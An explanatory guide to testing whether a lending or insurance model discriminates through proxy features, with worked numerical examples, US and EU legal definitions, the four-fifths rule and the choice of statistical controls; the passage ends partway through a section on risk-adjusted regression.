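# Testing whether an AI's decisions ignore a protected attribute when its allowed features are proxies

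## Protected attributes, allowed features and proxies

A protected attribute is a trait, such as race or sex, that law or policy forbids a decision-maker to use. In the United States, for example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by sex, age or marital status. Gillis explains in *The Input Fallacy* (2022) that this ban applies even when the trait would improve a prediction of default.

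Banks, employers and insurers now leave many decisions to statistical models. Such a model learns from past cases which features go with a good outcome, scores each new applicant, and turns the score into an approval, a refusal or a price. Auditing it for discrimination means finding out whether its decisions depend on the protected attribute, which it may not use. Reading the list of inputs is not enough, because allowed features such as an address, a school or a spending record often carry the same information as the protected attribute.

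The running example is an invented lender whose applicants each belong to one of two groups. The lender may not treat applicants differently because of their group.

| Letter | Meaning | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| A | protected attribute | group 1 or group 2 |
| X | allowed features, the model's inputs | income, credit score, postcode, school, card spending |
| L | controls, the features an auditor holds fixed when comparing groups | income, for instance |
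| D | decision | 1 for approval, 0 for refusal |
| Y | repayment | 1 if the borrower repays, 0 if not |
| Q | true ability to repay | on nobody's file |

The lender chooses X, and the auditor chooses L, which is often part of X. Y exists only for people who received a loan. Nobody observes Q directly. The credit score is an attempt to measure it, and repayment depends on both Q and luck.

### Why deleting the attribute settles little

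The obvious safeguard is to delete A from the data, which computer scientists call blindness, or fairness through unawareness. Gillis notes that a loan officer who has met an applicant cannot avoid knowing that person's race, whereas a company can show from its documentation that race was never an input. Deleting A also means that two applicants who differ only in A get the same score. But D may still vary with A, because a model can reconstruct A from the remaining data.

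Sometimes one feature is enough to infer the protected attribute A. A first name usually reveals sex, and in a segregated city a postcode is strong evidence of race. A model can also infer A by combining features that reveal nothing about it individually. Suppose the lender has 400 past borrowers, 200 from each group, with each group split evenly between two postcodes and between two schools.

| Postcode and school | Group 1 | Group 2 | Share who repaid |
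|---|---|---|---|
| North, Hill School | 90 | 10 | 88% |
| North, Lake School | 10 | 90 | 72% |
| South, Hill School | 10 | 90 | 72% |
| South, Lake School | 90 | 10 | 88% |

North, South, Hill and Lake each have 100 borrowers from each group, so an auditor who checks the features one at a time finds no link with A. But postcode and school together identify the group correctly 90% of the time. The last column is based on assumed repayment rates of 90% for group 1 and 70% for group 2, regardless of postcode and school. If the same people apply again, a model that approves anyone with a predicted chance of repayment of at least 80% will approve the top and bottom rows, which contain 180 of the 200 people in group 1 and 20 of the 200 in group 2. If the model were given A directly, it would approve everyone in group 1 and no one in group 2.

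Dwork and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, called this redundant encoding, where an explicit test for group membership is replaced by another test that is equivalent in practice. Redlining, the refusal of credit to whole neighbourhoods, is an old form of it. The version with two schools needs a model that can score a combination of postcode and school differently from the sum of their separate scores. A scorecard that only adds points for each could not use this proxy. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, gives a less artificial example, in which the language people speak at home predicts whether they are immigrants much better when combined with the country they live in.

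More often the cues are weak and numerous. In *Coming apart?*, Bertrand and Kamenica (2020) tried to predict Americans' group membership from survey answers about media and shopping. They used samples in which a blind guess would be right half the time. In 2009, they could tell liberals from conservatives with 57% accuracy using the single most predictive television show, and with 71% accuracy using all the shows a person watched. If 101 cues were each 57% accurate and independent, a majority vote among them would be right about 92% of the time, but the real gain is smaller because viewing habits overlap. From products and brands, they could tell men from women almost perfectly in every year, even after dropping every item that predicted sex with more than 75% accuracy by itself.

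That check matters because policymakers may expect companies to find and remove strong proxies, as *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) observes. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023) tested such removal on Adult, a standard dataset of census records. Classifiers still predicted the sensitive traits well, even after the researchers had removed those traits and the features highly correlated with them. The removal also made the models worse at their actual task.

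California prosecutors must make a first charging decision from police narratives without names, skin colour or explicit mentions of race. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested how well cases within a county could still be ranked by the chance that the arrested person was non-White. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen non-White case ranks above a randomly chosen White one, so 0.5 is chance. On 1,445 police reports, the AUC was 0.821 with all the information in the narrative and 0.702 with only the information the law permits. Also removing locations, hairstyle and eye colour lowered it to 0.627. It was 0.529 with only county demographics, the alleged offence and the structure of the text. The confidence intervals around 0.702 and 0.627 overlap slightly. The figures assume flawless redaction and rest on a language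 model's reading of the cues rather than on prosecutors' guesses, but they still show that a good deal of racial information remains after the redaction the law requires.

A model trained only to predict repayment can reconstruct A from its allowed features because training keeps whatever improves the prediction. If A correlates with something the lender did not record, such as family wealth, a combination of features that tracks A will improve the prediction. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a chapter from Stanford's MSE 125 course, simulates this with 5,000 people. The outcome depends on ability and modestly on group, and a variable resembling a postcode reflects both. The two groups' average predictions differ by 0.105 when the model uses group, ability and postcode, and by 0.147 when it uses postcode alone. However, the gap widens because the second model lacks ability as well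 as group. When only group is removed, the same procedure gives a gap of roughly 0.04. Deleting A can therefore narrow or widen a gap, depending on how good the remaining information about ability is.

Language models can link an allowed feature to a protected attribute without any lending data from the company that deploys them. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), researchers had language models set loan rates and replaced the applicant's stated race with the name of a university. The name activated the same internal layers as an explicit mention of race. This suggests that the models linked the university to race, but doesn't prove it, because one layer of a network handles many things.

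None of this proves that a given model uses A. Tschantz distinguishes the claim that postcode is a proxy for race, which describes a city, from the claim that a model uses postcode as a proxy for race. If both groups of the lender's borrowers had repaid equally often, postcode and school would have revealed A just as well, but training would not have led the model to use the combination. Only the absence of proxies is conclusive. If nothing in X, alone or combined, predicts A better than chance, then D cannot vary with A, because the model computes D only from X.

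Real data hardly ever look like that, and forcing them to discards useful information. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who observe that criteria relevant to a decision sometimes also reliably indicate group membership. Income is a clear example. A lender that removes everything that tracks A loses much of what it knows about Q.

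### The auditor's guess, also called a proxy

Auditors also use "proxy" to mean a guess at the protected attribute A itself. They need this guess because comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to each, and lenders often have no record of it. American mortgage lenders must record applicants' race, ethnicity and sex, but other consumer lenders mostly lack such data, according to *Awareness in Practice* (2019). Auditors without the data commonly guess A from surname and address. One method, in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), even uses the loan decision itself as evidence of the applicant's race.

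A proxy in the lender's model can lead the lender to deny an applicant a loan. The auditor's guess at the applicant's group affects only the measurement, but it can make that measurement misleading. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a score can be independent of the guessed group and still depend on the true one. "Guessed group label" is a better name for the auditor's substitute, so that "proxy" refers only to the feature in the model.

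### Holding other things fixed

Most audits compare groups among people who are alike in some respect. These comparisons use conditional probabilities. For example, P(D = 1 | A = 2), where the bar means "given", is the share of people in group 2 who are approved.

Suppose 100 people from each group apply. In group 1, 80 have a high income and 20 a low one; in group 2, 40 and 60. The lender approves 75% of high earners and 25% of low earners, whichever group they come from. Group 1 gets 60 + 5 = 65 approvals and group 2 gets 30 + 15 = 45, so P(D = 1 | A = 1) is 0.65 and P(D = 1 | A = 2) is 0.45. Once income joins the condition, the gap disappears:

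P(D = 1 | A = 1, L = high) = P(D = 1 | A = 2, L = high) = 0.75

The same is true for low earners, at 0.25, so D is conditionally independent of A given L. Whether this clears the lender depends on whether it was fair to hold income fixed.

With two income bands, an auditor can simply make the comparison in each. With dozens of features, most combinations contain one person or nobody, and auditors turn to regression, which fits a single equation to the whole file:

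D ≈ b₀ + b₁ × (group 2) + b₂ × (high income)

Each bracket is 1 for people it describes and 0 for everyone else. Without the income term, b₁ is −0.20, the raw gap. With it, b₁ is 0 and b₂ is 0.50. The regression compares people who already have the same income and averages the differences between groups. It doesn't fix anyone's income, although b₁ is usually read as "the effect of group, holding income fixed". Averaging can hide differences that run in opposite directions. If the lender favoured group 1 by 10 percentage points among high earners and group 2 by 10 points among low earners, b₁ would be about −0.03, which looks harmless.

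Comparing different people is also distinct from changing something about one person. Applicants who live in North tend to have the schools, incomes and shopping habits typical of North, so an auditor who selects them also selects for those traits. Overwriting the postcode field with "North" leaves the rest of the file unchanged. Tschantz calls selecting applicants "conditioning" and overwriting the field "intervening". Both are sure to give the same model output when the auditor fixes every input.

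### Reading a causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their effects. For the lender, Q → Y means ability to repay affects repayment. The chain A → income → D means that group membership affects income, perhaps through discrimination in the labour market, and that income affects the decision. Income is then a mediator between A and D. Holding income fixed removes any influence of A on D that runs through income, which an auditor may or may not want to do.

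A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and it can make them correlated even when neither affects the other. For example, steady work makes people more likely to keep a streaming subscription and to repay a loan. Subscribers therefore repay more often, but giving away subscriptions would not improve repayment. Among people with equally steady work, subscribers repay no more often than anyone else.

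Holding fixed a collider, a variable that two others affect, instead creates a link between those two. Loan acceptance can be a collider. Suppose half the applicants in each group can repay, and the lender accepts everyone in group 1 but only those in group 2 who can repay. Group (A) and ability to repay (Q) are unrelated among applicants, but among accepted borrowers, half of group 1 and all of group 2 can repay. Anyone who studies only accepted borrowers has held a collider fixed, perhaps without noticing.

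"Control for everything available" is therefore poor advice, because it means controlling for mediators and colliders as well as confounders. Data alone usually can't establish which role a variable plays, so the arrows in a causal diagram are assumptions, and two competent auditors may draw them differently.

### Testing a person and testing a model

Older methods for detecting discrimination were developed for human decision-makers, whose reasons are hidden, sometimes even from themselves. An investigator can compare a loan officer's past decisions or send in matched fictitious applicants, but cannot show the same officer the same file twice, with only the race changed, and expect a fresh decision. Removing race from the file does not guarantee that the officer will ignore it either. Walia and colleagues raise the possibility that when most cases in a place involve one group, people who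 aren't told the group will assume it is that one every time.

An auditor can run a model on any inputs, as often as they like, including on applicants who do not exist. Gillis and Spiess, in *Big Data and Discrimination*, therefore propose testing a lender's pricing rule in a controlled environment before it is used on customers, which also makes lenders easier to compare. Queries show how D responds to a postcode, but not whether the postcode is a proxy for A, which depends on who lives there. They also don't show whether the credit score measures Q equally well in both groups, because that is a property of the score rather than the model. An outside auditor may have only a file of past decisions and no access to the model, and is then not much better off than when auditing the loan officer.

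The auditor first states exactly which claim is being tested and chooses L. The next tests are whether D still varies with A among people with the same L, whether any feature is a proxy for A, and whether changing A in the input changes D. The auditor then compares the outcomes of accepted people across groups and uses a causal model to estimate what would have happened to the same person with a different A. The auditor also checks the measurements of X, Y and A, because errors in them can make any of these tests wrongly pass or fail.

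## Deciding which claim to test

A lender that says "our model does not use race" could mean at least five different things, and some of them can be true of a model while others are false. The auditor should write down the exact claim before comparing any applicants.

| Claim | Precise statement |
|---|---|
| Input claim | A is not in X, so the model computes D without it |
| Conditional independence | P(D = 1 \| A = 1, L = l) = P(D = 1 \| A = 2, L = l) for every value l of the controls |
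| Proxy claim | No feature in X, alone or combined, loses power to predict Y when the auditor adds A to the prediction |
| Single-cutoff claim | For one number t, the lender approves everyone in both groups whose P(Y = 1 \| X, A) is at least t, and nobody else |
| Counterfactual claim | In a stated causal model, each applicant would have received the same D had their A been different |

The single-cutoff claim conditions on A because two people with identical files can have different chances of repaying if the files lack something that differs between the groups.

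### One postcode model, five verdicts

Suppose the lender's model looks only at income and postcode, and approves anyone whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 80%. Each group has 100 applicants with high incomes and 100 with low incomes. Low earners repay 60% of the time, so the model refuses them all. Landlords have long steered group 2 away from the North postcode, so 80 high earners from group 1 live there and only 20 from group 2. The other high earners live in the South postcode. The model approves high earners in North and refuses those in South.

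The model could have learned to do this for either of two reasons. In the factory case, a large employer in South is closing, so high earners repay 90% of the time in North and 70% in South, regardless of group. In the savings case, the address makes no difference. High earners in group 1 repay 90% of the time and those in group 2 repay 70%, because their families have less savings, which the lender does not record. High earners then repay 86% of the time in North (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70%) and 74% in South. The model makes the same 400 decisions in both cases.

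| Claim | Factory case | Savings case |
|---|---|---|
| Input claim | holds | holds |
| Conditional independence, L = income | fails | fails |
| Conditional independence, L = income and postcode | holds | holds |
| Proxy claim | holds | fails |
| Single-cutoff claim | holds | fails |
| Counterfactual claim, if group affects address | fails | fails |

Among high earners, the lender approves 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 2, so the decision D varies with the protected attribute A when income is held fixed. Controlling for postcode as well removes the gap, but this would happen with any model whose only inputs are income and postcode, because people with the same inputs get the same decision.

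The proxy claim depends on why postcode predicts repayment. In the factory case, North's high earners repay 20 percentage points more often than South's, both overall and within each group. In the savings case, the overall difference is 12 points but the difference within each group is zero, so postcode predicts repayment only as a stand-in for A. The single-cutoff claim fails in the savings case because the lender refuses 20 people in group 1 who have a 90% chance of repaying and approves 20 in group 2 who have a 70% chance.

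The counterfactual claim is false for this model if group affects where people live but not what they earn. If the 100 high earners in group 2 had belonged to group 1, 80 of them would live in North instead of 20, so at least 60 would have received a different decision. An auditor who assumed that group has no effect on address would pass the same model.

These claims also need different evidence. The lender's documentation can settle the input claim, and a file of past decisions with group labels can settle conditional independence. The proxy and single-cutoff claims need repayment data, which the lender doesn't have for the applicants it refused. The counterfactual claim needs causal assumptions that a file of decisions can't supply.

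### What counts as proxy discrimination

Researchers disagree about how to define proxy discrimination, and the proxy claim above follows only one definition. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, treat it as a special form of disparate impact, the American legal term for a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group. In their definition, the practice must also be useful to the firm at least partly because of that disproportionate effect. This can happen because the firm wants to exclude the group, as in redlining. It can also happen unintentionally, when the protected trait predicts what the firm cares about and no permitted data captures that information more directly.

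Their main example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to testing for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because it reveals something about a person's genes. If the model included genetic information, membership would probably stop predicting claims, so the insurer is discriminating by proxy on genetics. It is probably not discriminating by proxy on race, even if Black customers pay more, because membership would predict claims just as well in a model that included race. The conclusion about race assumes factors such as income and access to healthcare explain any racial differences in life expectancy.

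Tschantz doesn't choose one definition. He breaks the existing ones into seven elements, most of which can hold to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Capacity:** the feature can recover the protected attribute.
- **Proxy use:** the feature affects the model's output.
- **Target unused:** the model does not use the attribute itself.
- **Bottom-line impact:** decisions vary with the attribute.
- **Consequential use:** using the feature causes that variation.
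- **Capacity-induced use:** the model uses the feature because it can recover the attribute.
- **Substitution:** the model uses the feature because the attribute is unavailable.

Prince and Schwarcz's definition amounts to capacity-induced use. The postcode in the factory case has the first five elements but not the last two, because a model given A would rely on postcode just as much. Tschantz doesn't set a minimum number of elements, so his list is better for describing what an auditor found than for deciding whether a model passes.

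He does show why capacity alone is too broad. A genetic test for the sickle-cell allele correlates with race, but calling the test a proxy for race would be odd when a doctor uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia. One definition he reviews requires the protected trait to cause the proxy, which is too narrow for some purposes. An employer who wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs might ask applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health makes people cheaper to insure and more willing to do this work, so willingness is a sign of likely costs even though neither causes the other.

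In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) use European case law to identify algorithms that are "inherently discriminatory". They adopt Tschantz's conditions of capacity and use but make capacity much stricter, requiring the feature to have an inextricable link to the protected trait. They infer from the court decisions that this link must be deterministic, whereas a statistical association is enough for weaker forms of discrimination. Pregnancy has such a link to sex, and a combination of features can too. For example, if a school admitted only boys until a certain year, then only men can both have attended it and be above a certain age.

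An overall measure of association can miss a link of this kind. In the Adult census data, Weerts and colleagues found 19,715 men and one woman recorded as "husband", and 2,328 women and three men recorded as "wife". The mutual information between sex and the relationship field was only 0.271, on a scale where 1 means that each fully determines the other, because other categories, such as "not in family", contain many people of both sexes.

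The definitions disagree even on simple cases. In *James v Eastleigh*, a British case from 1990, a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Only men could be disadvantaged by the rule, so it was inherently discriminatory. But if the pool wanted to help pensioners, the criterion was useful for reasons other than its link to sex, so Prince and Schwarcz's definition would probably not cover it.

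| Example | Capacity and use only | Prince and Schwarcz | Weerts and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode, factory case | yes | no | no |
| Postcode, savings case | yes | yes | no |
| Free swimming at pension age | yes | probably not | yes |

### Treatment and impact in American law

The applicable law determines which of these claims matters to an auditor who works for a court, a regulator or a compliance department. American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, from disparate impact. Disparate treatment requires either an explicit classification by the trait or an intention to discriminate. Weerts and colleagues note that most scholars have therefore assumed a company avoids disparate treatment by leaving the trait out of the model, unless someone deliberately chose variables to disadvantage the group. Under that assumption,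 an auditor checks the input claim and then looks for evidence of intent.

A disparate impact case, which the Supreme Court recognised for employment in *Griggs* (1971), starts with a gap in results between groups. The company can defend the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate business need, and the challenger can reply that a less harmful practice would serve that need as well. Conditional independence, with L limited to features that the business need justifies, is the closest of the five claims to this procedure, though it is not an exact match.

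How much this protects against proxies depends on what counts as a business need. Prince and Schwarcz argue that firms can easily defend a model that discriminates by proxy, because its predictions serve the business. Tschantz cites a stricter proposal by the legal scholars Grimmelmann and Westreich, under which an employer would have to show that its scores explain job performance rather than correlate with it. Applied to lending, the choice between these standards would decide the savings case, because the lender could show that postcode predicts repayment but not that postcode explains it.

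In 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test", or disparate impact, from Regulation B, the federal consumer credit regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Regulation B had recognised the test since 1977. The final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), was published on 22 April and took effect on 21 July. Neutral criteria can still violate the Act if they "function as proxies for protected characteristics" and someone designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. A credit-scoring system still may not use any protected trait as a variable except age, which it may use if age does not count against elderly applicants.

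The Supreme Court has read disparate impact into the Fair Housing Act partly because that statute refers to the effects of actions. The Bureau's main argument is that the credit statute contains no such language. It also worries that the effects test pushes lenders to consider race to avoid liability. Opponents point to a 1976 Senate report stating that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a creditor's practices. Two federal appeals courts had accepted disparate-impact claims under the credit statute and two others had assumed such claims were possible, though the Bureau objects that none of them analysed the text closely.

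Courts may reject the Bureau's reading. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in Washington to overturn the rule (National Consumer Law Center [NCLC], *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*). A second suit followed in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). NCLC, an advocacy group that represents the plaintiffs in the Massachusetts case, notes that borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and over other loans under some state laws.

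Under the new Regulation B, the factory and savings cases are probably treated the same way. Using postcode is lawful under the Act if nobody at the lender meant to disadvantage group 2, even where it is useful only as a stand-in for A, but unlawful if a manager chose it because of who lives in South, even where a factory closure makes it genuinely predictive. To distinguish these situations, an auditor needs design documents, emails and records of rejected alternatives as well as inputs and decisions.

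A lender might learn from its own audit that postcode works only as a stand-in for A, and keep using it because it is profitable. The rule does not settle whether that knowledge amounts to intention, so courts will have to decide. Some commenters asked the CFPB to state that statistical imbalances alone do not prove disparate treatment, and others asked it to confirm that lenders may keep guessing applicants' groups to check their own compliance. The CFPB declined to add either clarification.

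### State rules for automated decisions and insurance

Colorado has also moved away from a general duty to prevent discriminatory results. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination, but the state replaced it before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, drops that duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Instead, it sets requirements on transparency, documentation and consumer rights when an automated tool materially influences a consequential decision. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

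Discriminatory decisions are still unlawful. Developers and users of these tools remain liable under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law, in proportion to their fault, as Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* explains. The new law does not supply a statistical test, so the auditor must take the claim from the older one.

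A separate 2021 Colorado statute for insurers comes closer to supplying one. It covers outside consumer data and algorithms that use it. Under the statute, data or a model discriminates unfairly if it correlates with a protected trait and produces a disproportionately negative outcome, beyond what its reasonable correlation with insurance losses and costs would justify. Regulation 10-1-1 requires life insurers to govern their models and document their testing, and Colorado extended it to car and health insurers in October 2025. In 2023, the state's Division of Insurance proposed a more specific test for life insurers. They would guess applicants' race from names and addresses, use regression to compare approvals by race, and investigate individual variables if they found a statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points. The division had not adopted that draft when it extended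 the regulation.

New York's insurance regulator issued guidance on existing law in Circular Letter No. 7 of July 2024. Under this guidance, an insurer should first check whether its data or model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected class. If so, it should look for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation, and then for a less discriminatory alternative. This sequence closely follows disparate impact analysis, so an auditor using it would look for a gap in results and the reasons for it, whatever the insurer intended.

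### Direct and indirect discrimination in the EU

EU law instead distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait, whether or not this is intended. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts people with the trait at a particular disadvantage. A company can justify indirect discrimination by showing that the rule is a proportionate way of reaching a legitimate aim, but it can almost never justify direct discrimination. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice ruled against using gender to set insurance premiums, even though gender helps to predict claims.

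Whether a proxy counts as direct or indirect discrimination can therefore decide the case. According to Weerts and colleagues, British courts require an exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages has the protected trait. The Court of Justice is less strict. In *WABE* (2021), it held that an employer's ban on all visible signs of political, philosophical or religious belief was not inherently discriminatory, but that a ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be, since some religions require a head covering. The correspondence was not exact, because the narrower ban would also affect someone wearing a large political badge. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), however, the court refused to infer ethnic origin from country of birth.

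Judges often ask whether the claimant would have been treated better but for the protected trait. That resembles the counterfactual claim, but a decision that fails the counterfactual claim is not automatically direct discrimination. In one British case, a manager dismissed a woman after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that this would not have happened had she not been a woman, but the tribunal held that the reason was the breakdown of the relationship. For direct discrimination, the trait, or a criterion inextricably linked to it, must have significantly influenced the treatment.

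The lender's use of postcode would most likely count as indirect discrimination, because postcode is far from a perfect indicator of group. One in five high earners in North belongs to group 2, and one in five in South belongs to group 1. The lender could then defend its use of postcode with evidence about repayment, and the auditor would have to assess whether that evidence is good enough.

### The four-fifths rule as a first screen

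Before testing any of these claims in detail, many auditors compare the groups' raw selection rates. Under a rule of thumb for hiring adopted in 1978, American enforcement agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The postcode model approves 80 of 200 applicants in group 1 (40%) and 20 of 200 in group 2 (10%). The ratio of these rates is 0.25, far below the 0.8 threshold.

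The rule's main advantage is that it needs only decisions and group labels. A regulator can apply it to hundreds of companies without access to their models, and no company can improve its ratio by persuading the auditor to add controls. The rule also directs effort to where results differ greatly between groups. According to Tschantz, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has followed a similar policy of bringing disparate-impact cases only when the whole selection process shows an adverse impact.

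The ratio is weak evidence about how a model treats people, whether the lender passes or fails the rule. In the earlier example, income explained the whole gap, but the lender fails because approval rates of 65% and 45% give a ratio of 0.69. Now suppose that 80 of 100 applicants in group 2 have high incomes, compared with 40 of 100 in group 1. The lender approves 75% of high earners and 25% of low earners in group 1, but only 60% and 10% in group 2. Group 2 still gets more approvals, 50 to 45, so the lender passes despite treating group 2 worse at every income.

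The ratio also doesn't account for sample size. With ten applicants per group, five approvals against three give a ratio of 0.6, which could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 per group, approval rates of 50% and 42% pass at 0.84, even though the gap is 8,000 approvals and chance is very unlikely to produce it. And the result depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals. Approval rates of 98% and 90% pass at 0.92, but the second group is refused five times as often as the first.

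Auditors should therefore report the ratio with a significance test and the refusal rates, and treat a low ratio as a reason to investigate. A high ratio should not end an audit when there are other grounds for suspicion. Even in employment law, Tschantz notes, private plaintiffs can challenge one step of a selection process when the final totals show no adverse impact.

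## Choosing which features to control for

The choice of control features, L, can almost entirely determine whether an auditor finds a gap among applicants with the same values for those features. Leaving out a relevant feature can produce a misleading gap, a problem statisticians call omitted-variable bias. Controlling for a feature with no legitimate bearing on the decision can hide a real gap, an error the legal scholar Ian Ayres calls included-variable bias.

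### One lender, three different gaps

Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply to the lender. Its model uses income and whether applicants do most of their card spending in discount shops. High earners repay 90% of the time and low earners 70%, regardless of where they shop or which group they belong to, so discount shopping doesn't help predict repayment once income is known.

| Income and shopping | Group 1 | Group 2 | Share approved | Share who would repay |
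|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, ordinary shops | 640 | 160 | 90% | 90% |
| High, discount shops | 160 | 240 | 40% | 90% |
| Low, ordinary shops | 160 | 240 | 60% | 70% |
| Low, discount shops | 40 | 360 | 10% | 70% |

Within each row, who gets a loan depends only on details in the file unrelated to group or repayment. The lender approves 740 people in group 1 and 420 in group 2.

| Controls | Gap in approval rates |
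|---|---|
| None | 32 points |
| Income | 20 points |
| Income and discount shopping | 0 points |

Income accounts for 12 of the 32 points. Within each group, high earners are 30 percentage points more likely to get a loan than low earners. High earners make up 80% of group 1 but only 40% of group 2, so income alone produces a gap of 0.30 × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.12. An auditor who doesn't control for income blames the lender for those 12 points.

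Discount shopping accounts for the other 20 points. It lowers an applicant's chance of approval by 50 points, and 60% of group 2 shop this way compared with 20% of group 1. Multiplying the 50-point drop by the 40-point difference between the groups gives 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20. Controlling for discount shopping removes these 20 points, just as the earlier control removed the 12. But the lender has no business reason for these refusals, so this time the control hides a real gap.

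The auditor needs evidence about repayment to distinguish the two cases, because the decisions could be the same in both. If discount shoppers really did default more often, the lender might have made those decisions with good reason, and the 20-point figure would be the misleading one.

A common way to avoid this choice is to control for everything on file, which researchers call a kitchen-sink regression. This can still be informative when a loan officer makes the decisions, because a remaining gap suggests that the officer reacted to the applicant's group or to something unrecorded that correlates with it. But it is useless for a model that doesn't receive the protected attribute A, because no gap can remain, as with the postcode model.

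### The diploma at Duke Power

In 1955, the Duke Power Company, the employer in *Griggs*, began requiring a high school diploma for promotion. Black employees were much less likely than white employees to have one, and the Supreme Court found that the requirement had little to do with job performance. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, quote Ayres's point that controlling for diplomas would probably have reduced the racial gap. That reduction would not have helped the company's case, because the diploma requirement was the practice being challenged.

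A later version of the paper, *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, turns the case into a small model. Experience is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups. An employee with a diploma has a chance of promotion equal to their experience, and an employee without one has no chance. Suppose 70% of white employees and 30% of Black employees have diplomas. Average experience is 0.5, so the company promotes 35% of white employees and 15% of Black employees. The full gap of 20 percentage points remains after controlling for experience alone, but disappears after controlling for diplomas as well.

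Both calculations are correct. The company treated Black and white diploma holders alike, which matters for a disparate treatment claim. It also promoted equally experienced Black employees less often because of a requirement it couldn't justify, and that was the claim before the court.

Controlling for a feature can hide discriminatory intent as well as discriminatory effects. Where lenders redlined minority neighbourhoods, an auditor who compared Black and white applicants within each neighbourhood would have found no discrimination. Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, argue that researchers looking for intentional discrimination often control for too much. When researchers control for a feature, they assume, usually without saying so, that its use had no racial motive.

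A feature can be a fair control even if one group has it less often. Grossman and colleagues give the example of a technology company that requires software engineers to have a computer science degree. Fewer Black applicants have the degree, but it teaches skills the job needs, so an auditor can reasonably compare applicants who hold it.

### Controls that the employer or lender produced

Pay studies often control for pay grade and department, according to *Omitted Variable Bias's Cousin* (2023), by the consultancy Edgeworth Economics. But employers decide who gets which grade. Lawyers and economists call a control tainted if discrimination may have influenced it.

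Suppose an employer has 100 men and 100 women who are equally good at their jobs. Senior staff earn $60,000 and junior staff $40,000, and the employer has promoted 60 of the men but only 30 of the women. So men earn $52,000 on average and women $46,000. If an auditor controls for rank, the $6,000 gap disappears, even though unequal promotion caused all of it.

Controlling for rank can even hide unequal pay for equal ability within a rank. If women have to be better than men to win promotion, the senior women are on average better than the senior men. So are the junior women compared with the junior men, because they include women whom the employer should have promoted. An employer that pays men and women equally at each rank is then underpaying women for their ability.

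Dropping rank isn't safe either, because senior staff may do harder work. A better approach is to audit promotion as a separate decision, using controls the employer did not set, such as qualifications and experience before hiring. If men and women with similar records reach senior posts equally often, rank is a more defensible control for pay. Appraisals are harder to check because they record a manager's opinion. If a job has countable results, such as sales, the auditor can check whether men and women with the same results get the same ratings.

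A lender's past decisions also affect some of its inputs. If staff once gave group 2 lower credit limits, the same monthly spending would use a larger share of each limit and look like heavier borrowing. An auditor who controls for that share would then treat the effect of an earlier decision as a fact about the applicant.

### Limiting how much a control can explain

Many features, such as postcode, are neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Ayres proposed keeping them in the regression but capping their coefficients at a level the decision-maker can justify.

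In the example with discount shops, the uncapped coefficient on discount shopping is −0.50, a 50-point penalty. Since shopping doesn't predict repayment, the auditor would cap the coefficient at zero, and the 20-point gap would return. If repayment records instead justified a 10-point penalty, discount shopping could explain 4 points of the gap (0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04), leaving 16 points unexplained.

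Jung and colleagues object that specific caps are hard to work out and defend, and a lender with 300 inputs would need to justify 300 of them.

### Comparing applicants at equal risk

Jung and colleagues replace the list of controls with a single one, the person's estimated risk. They call the method risk-adjusted regression.

The auditor begins by training a separate model on past borrowers to predict repayment. This model uses everything on file, including A, and the auditor then applies it to all applicants:

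risk = P(Y = 1 | X, A)

Leaving A out can make the estimates wrong for a whole group. Women, for instance, reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model that ignores sex overestimates women's chances of reoffending.

Next, the auditor compares decisions between groups, holding only risk fixed:

D ≈ b₀ + b₁ × (group 2) + b₂ × risk

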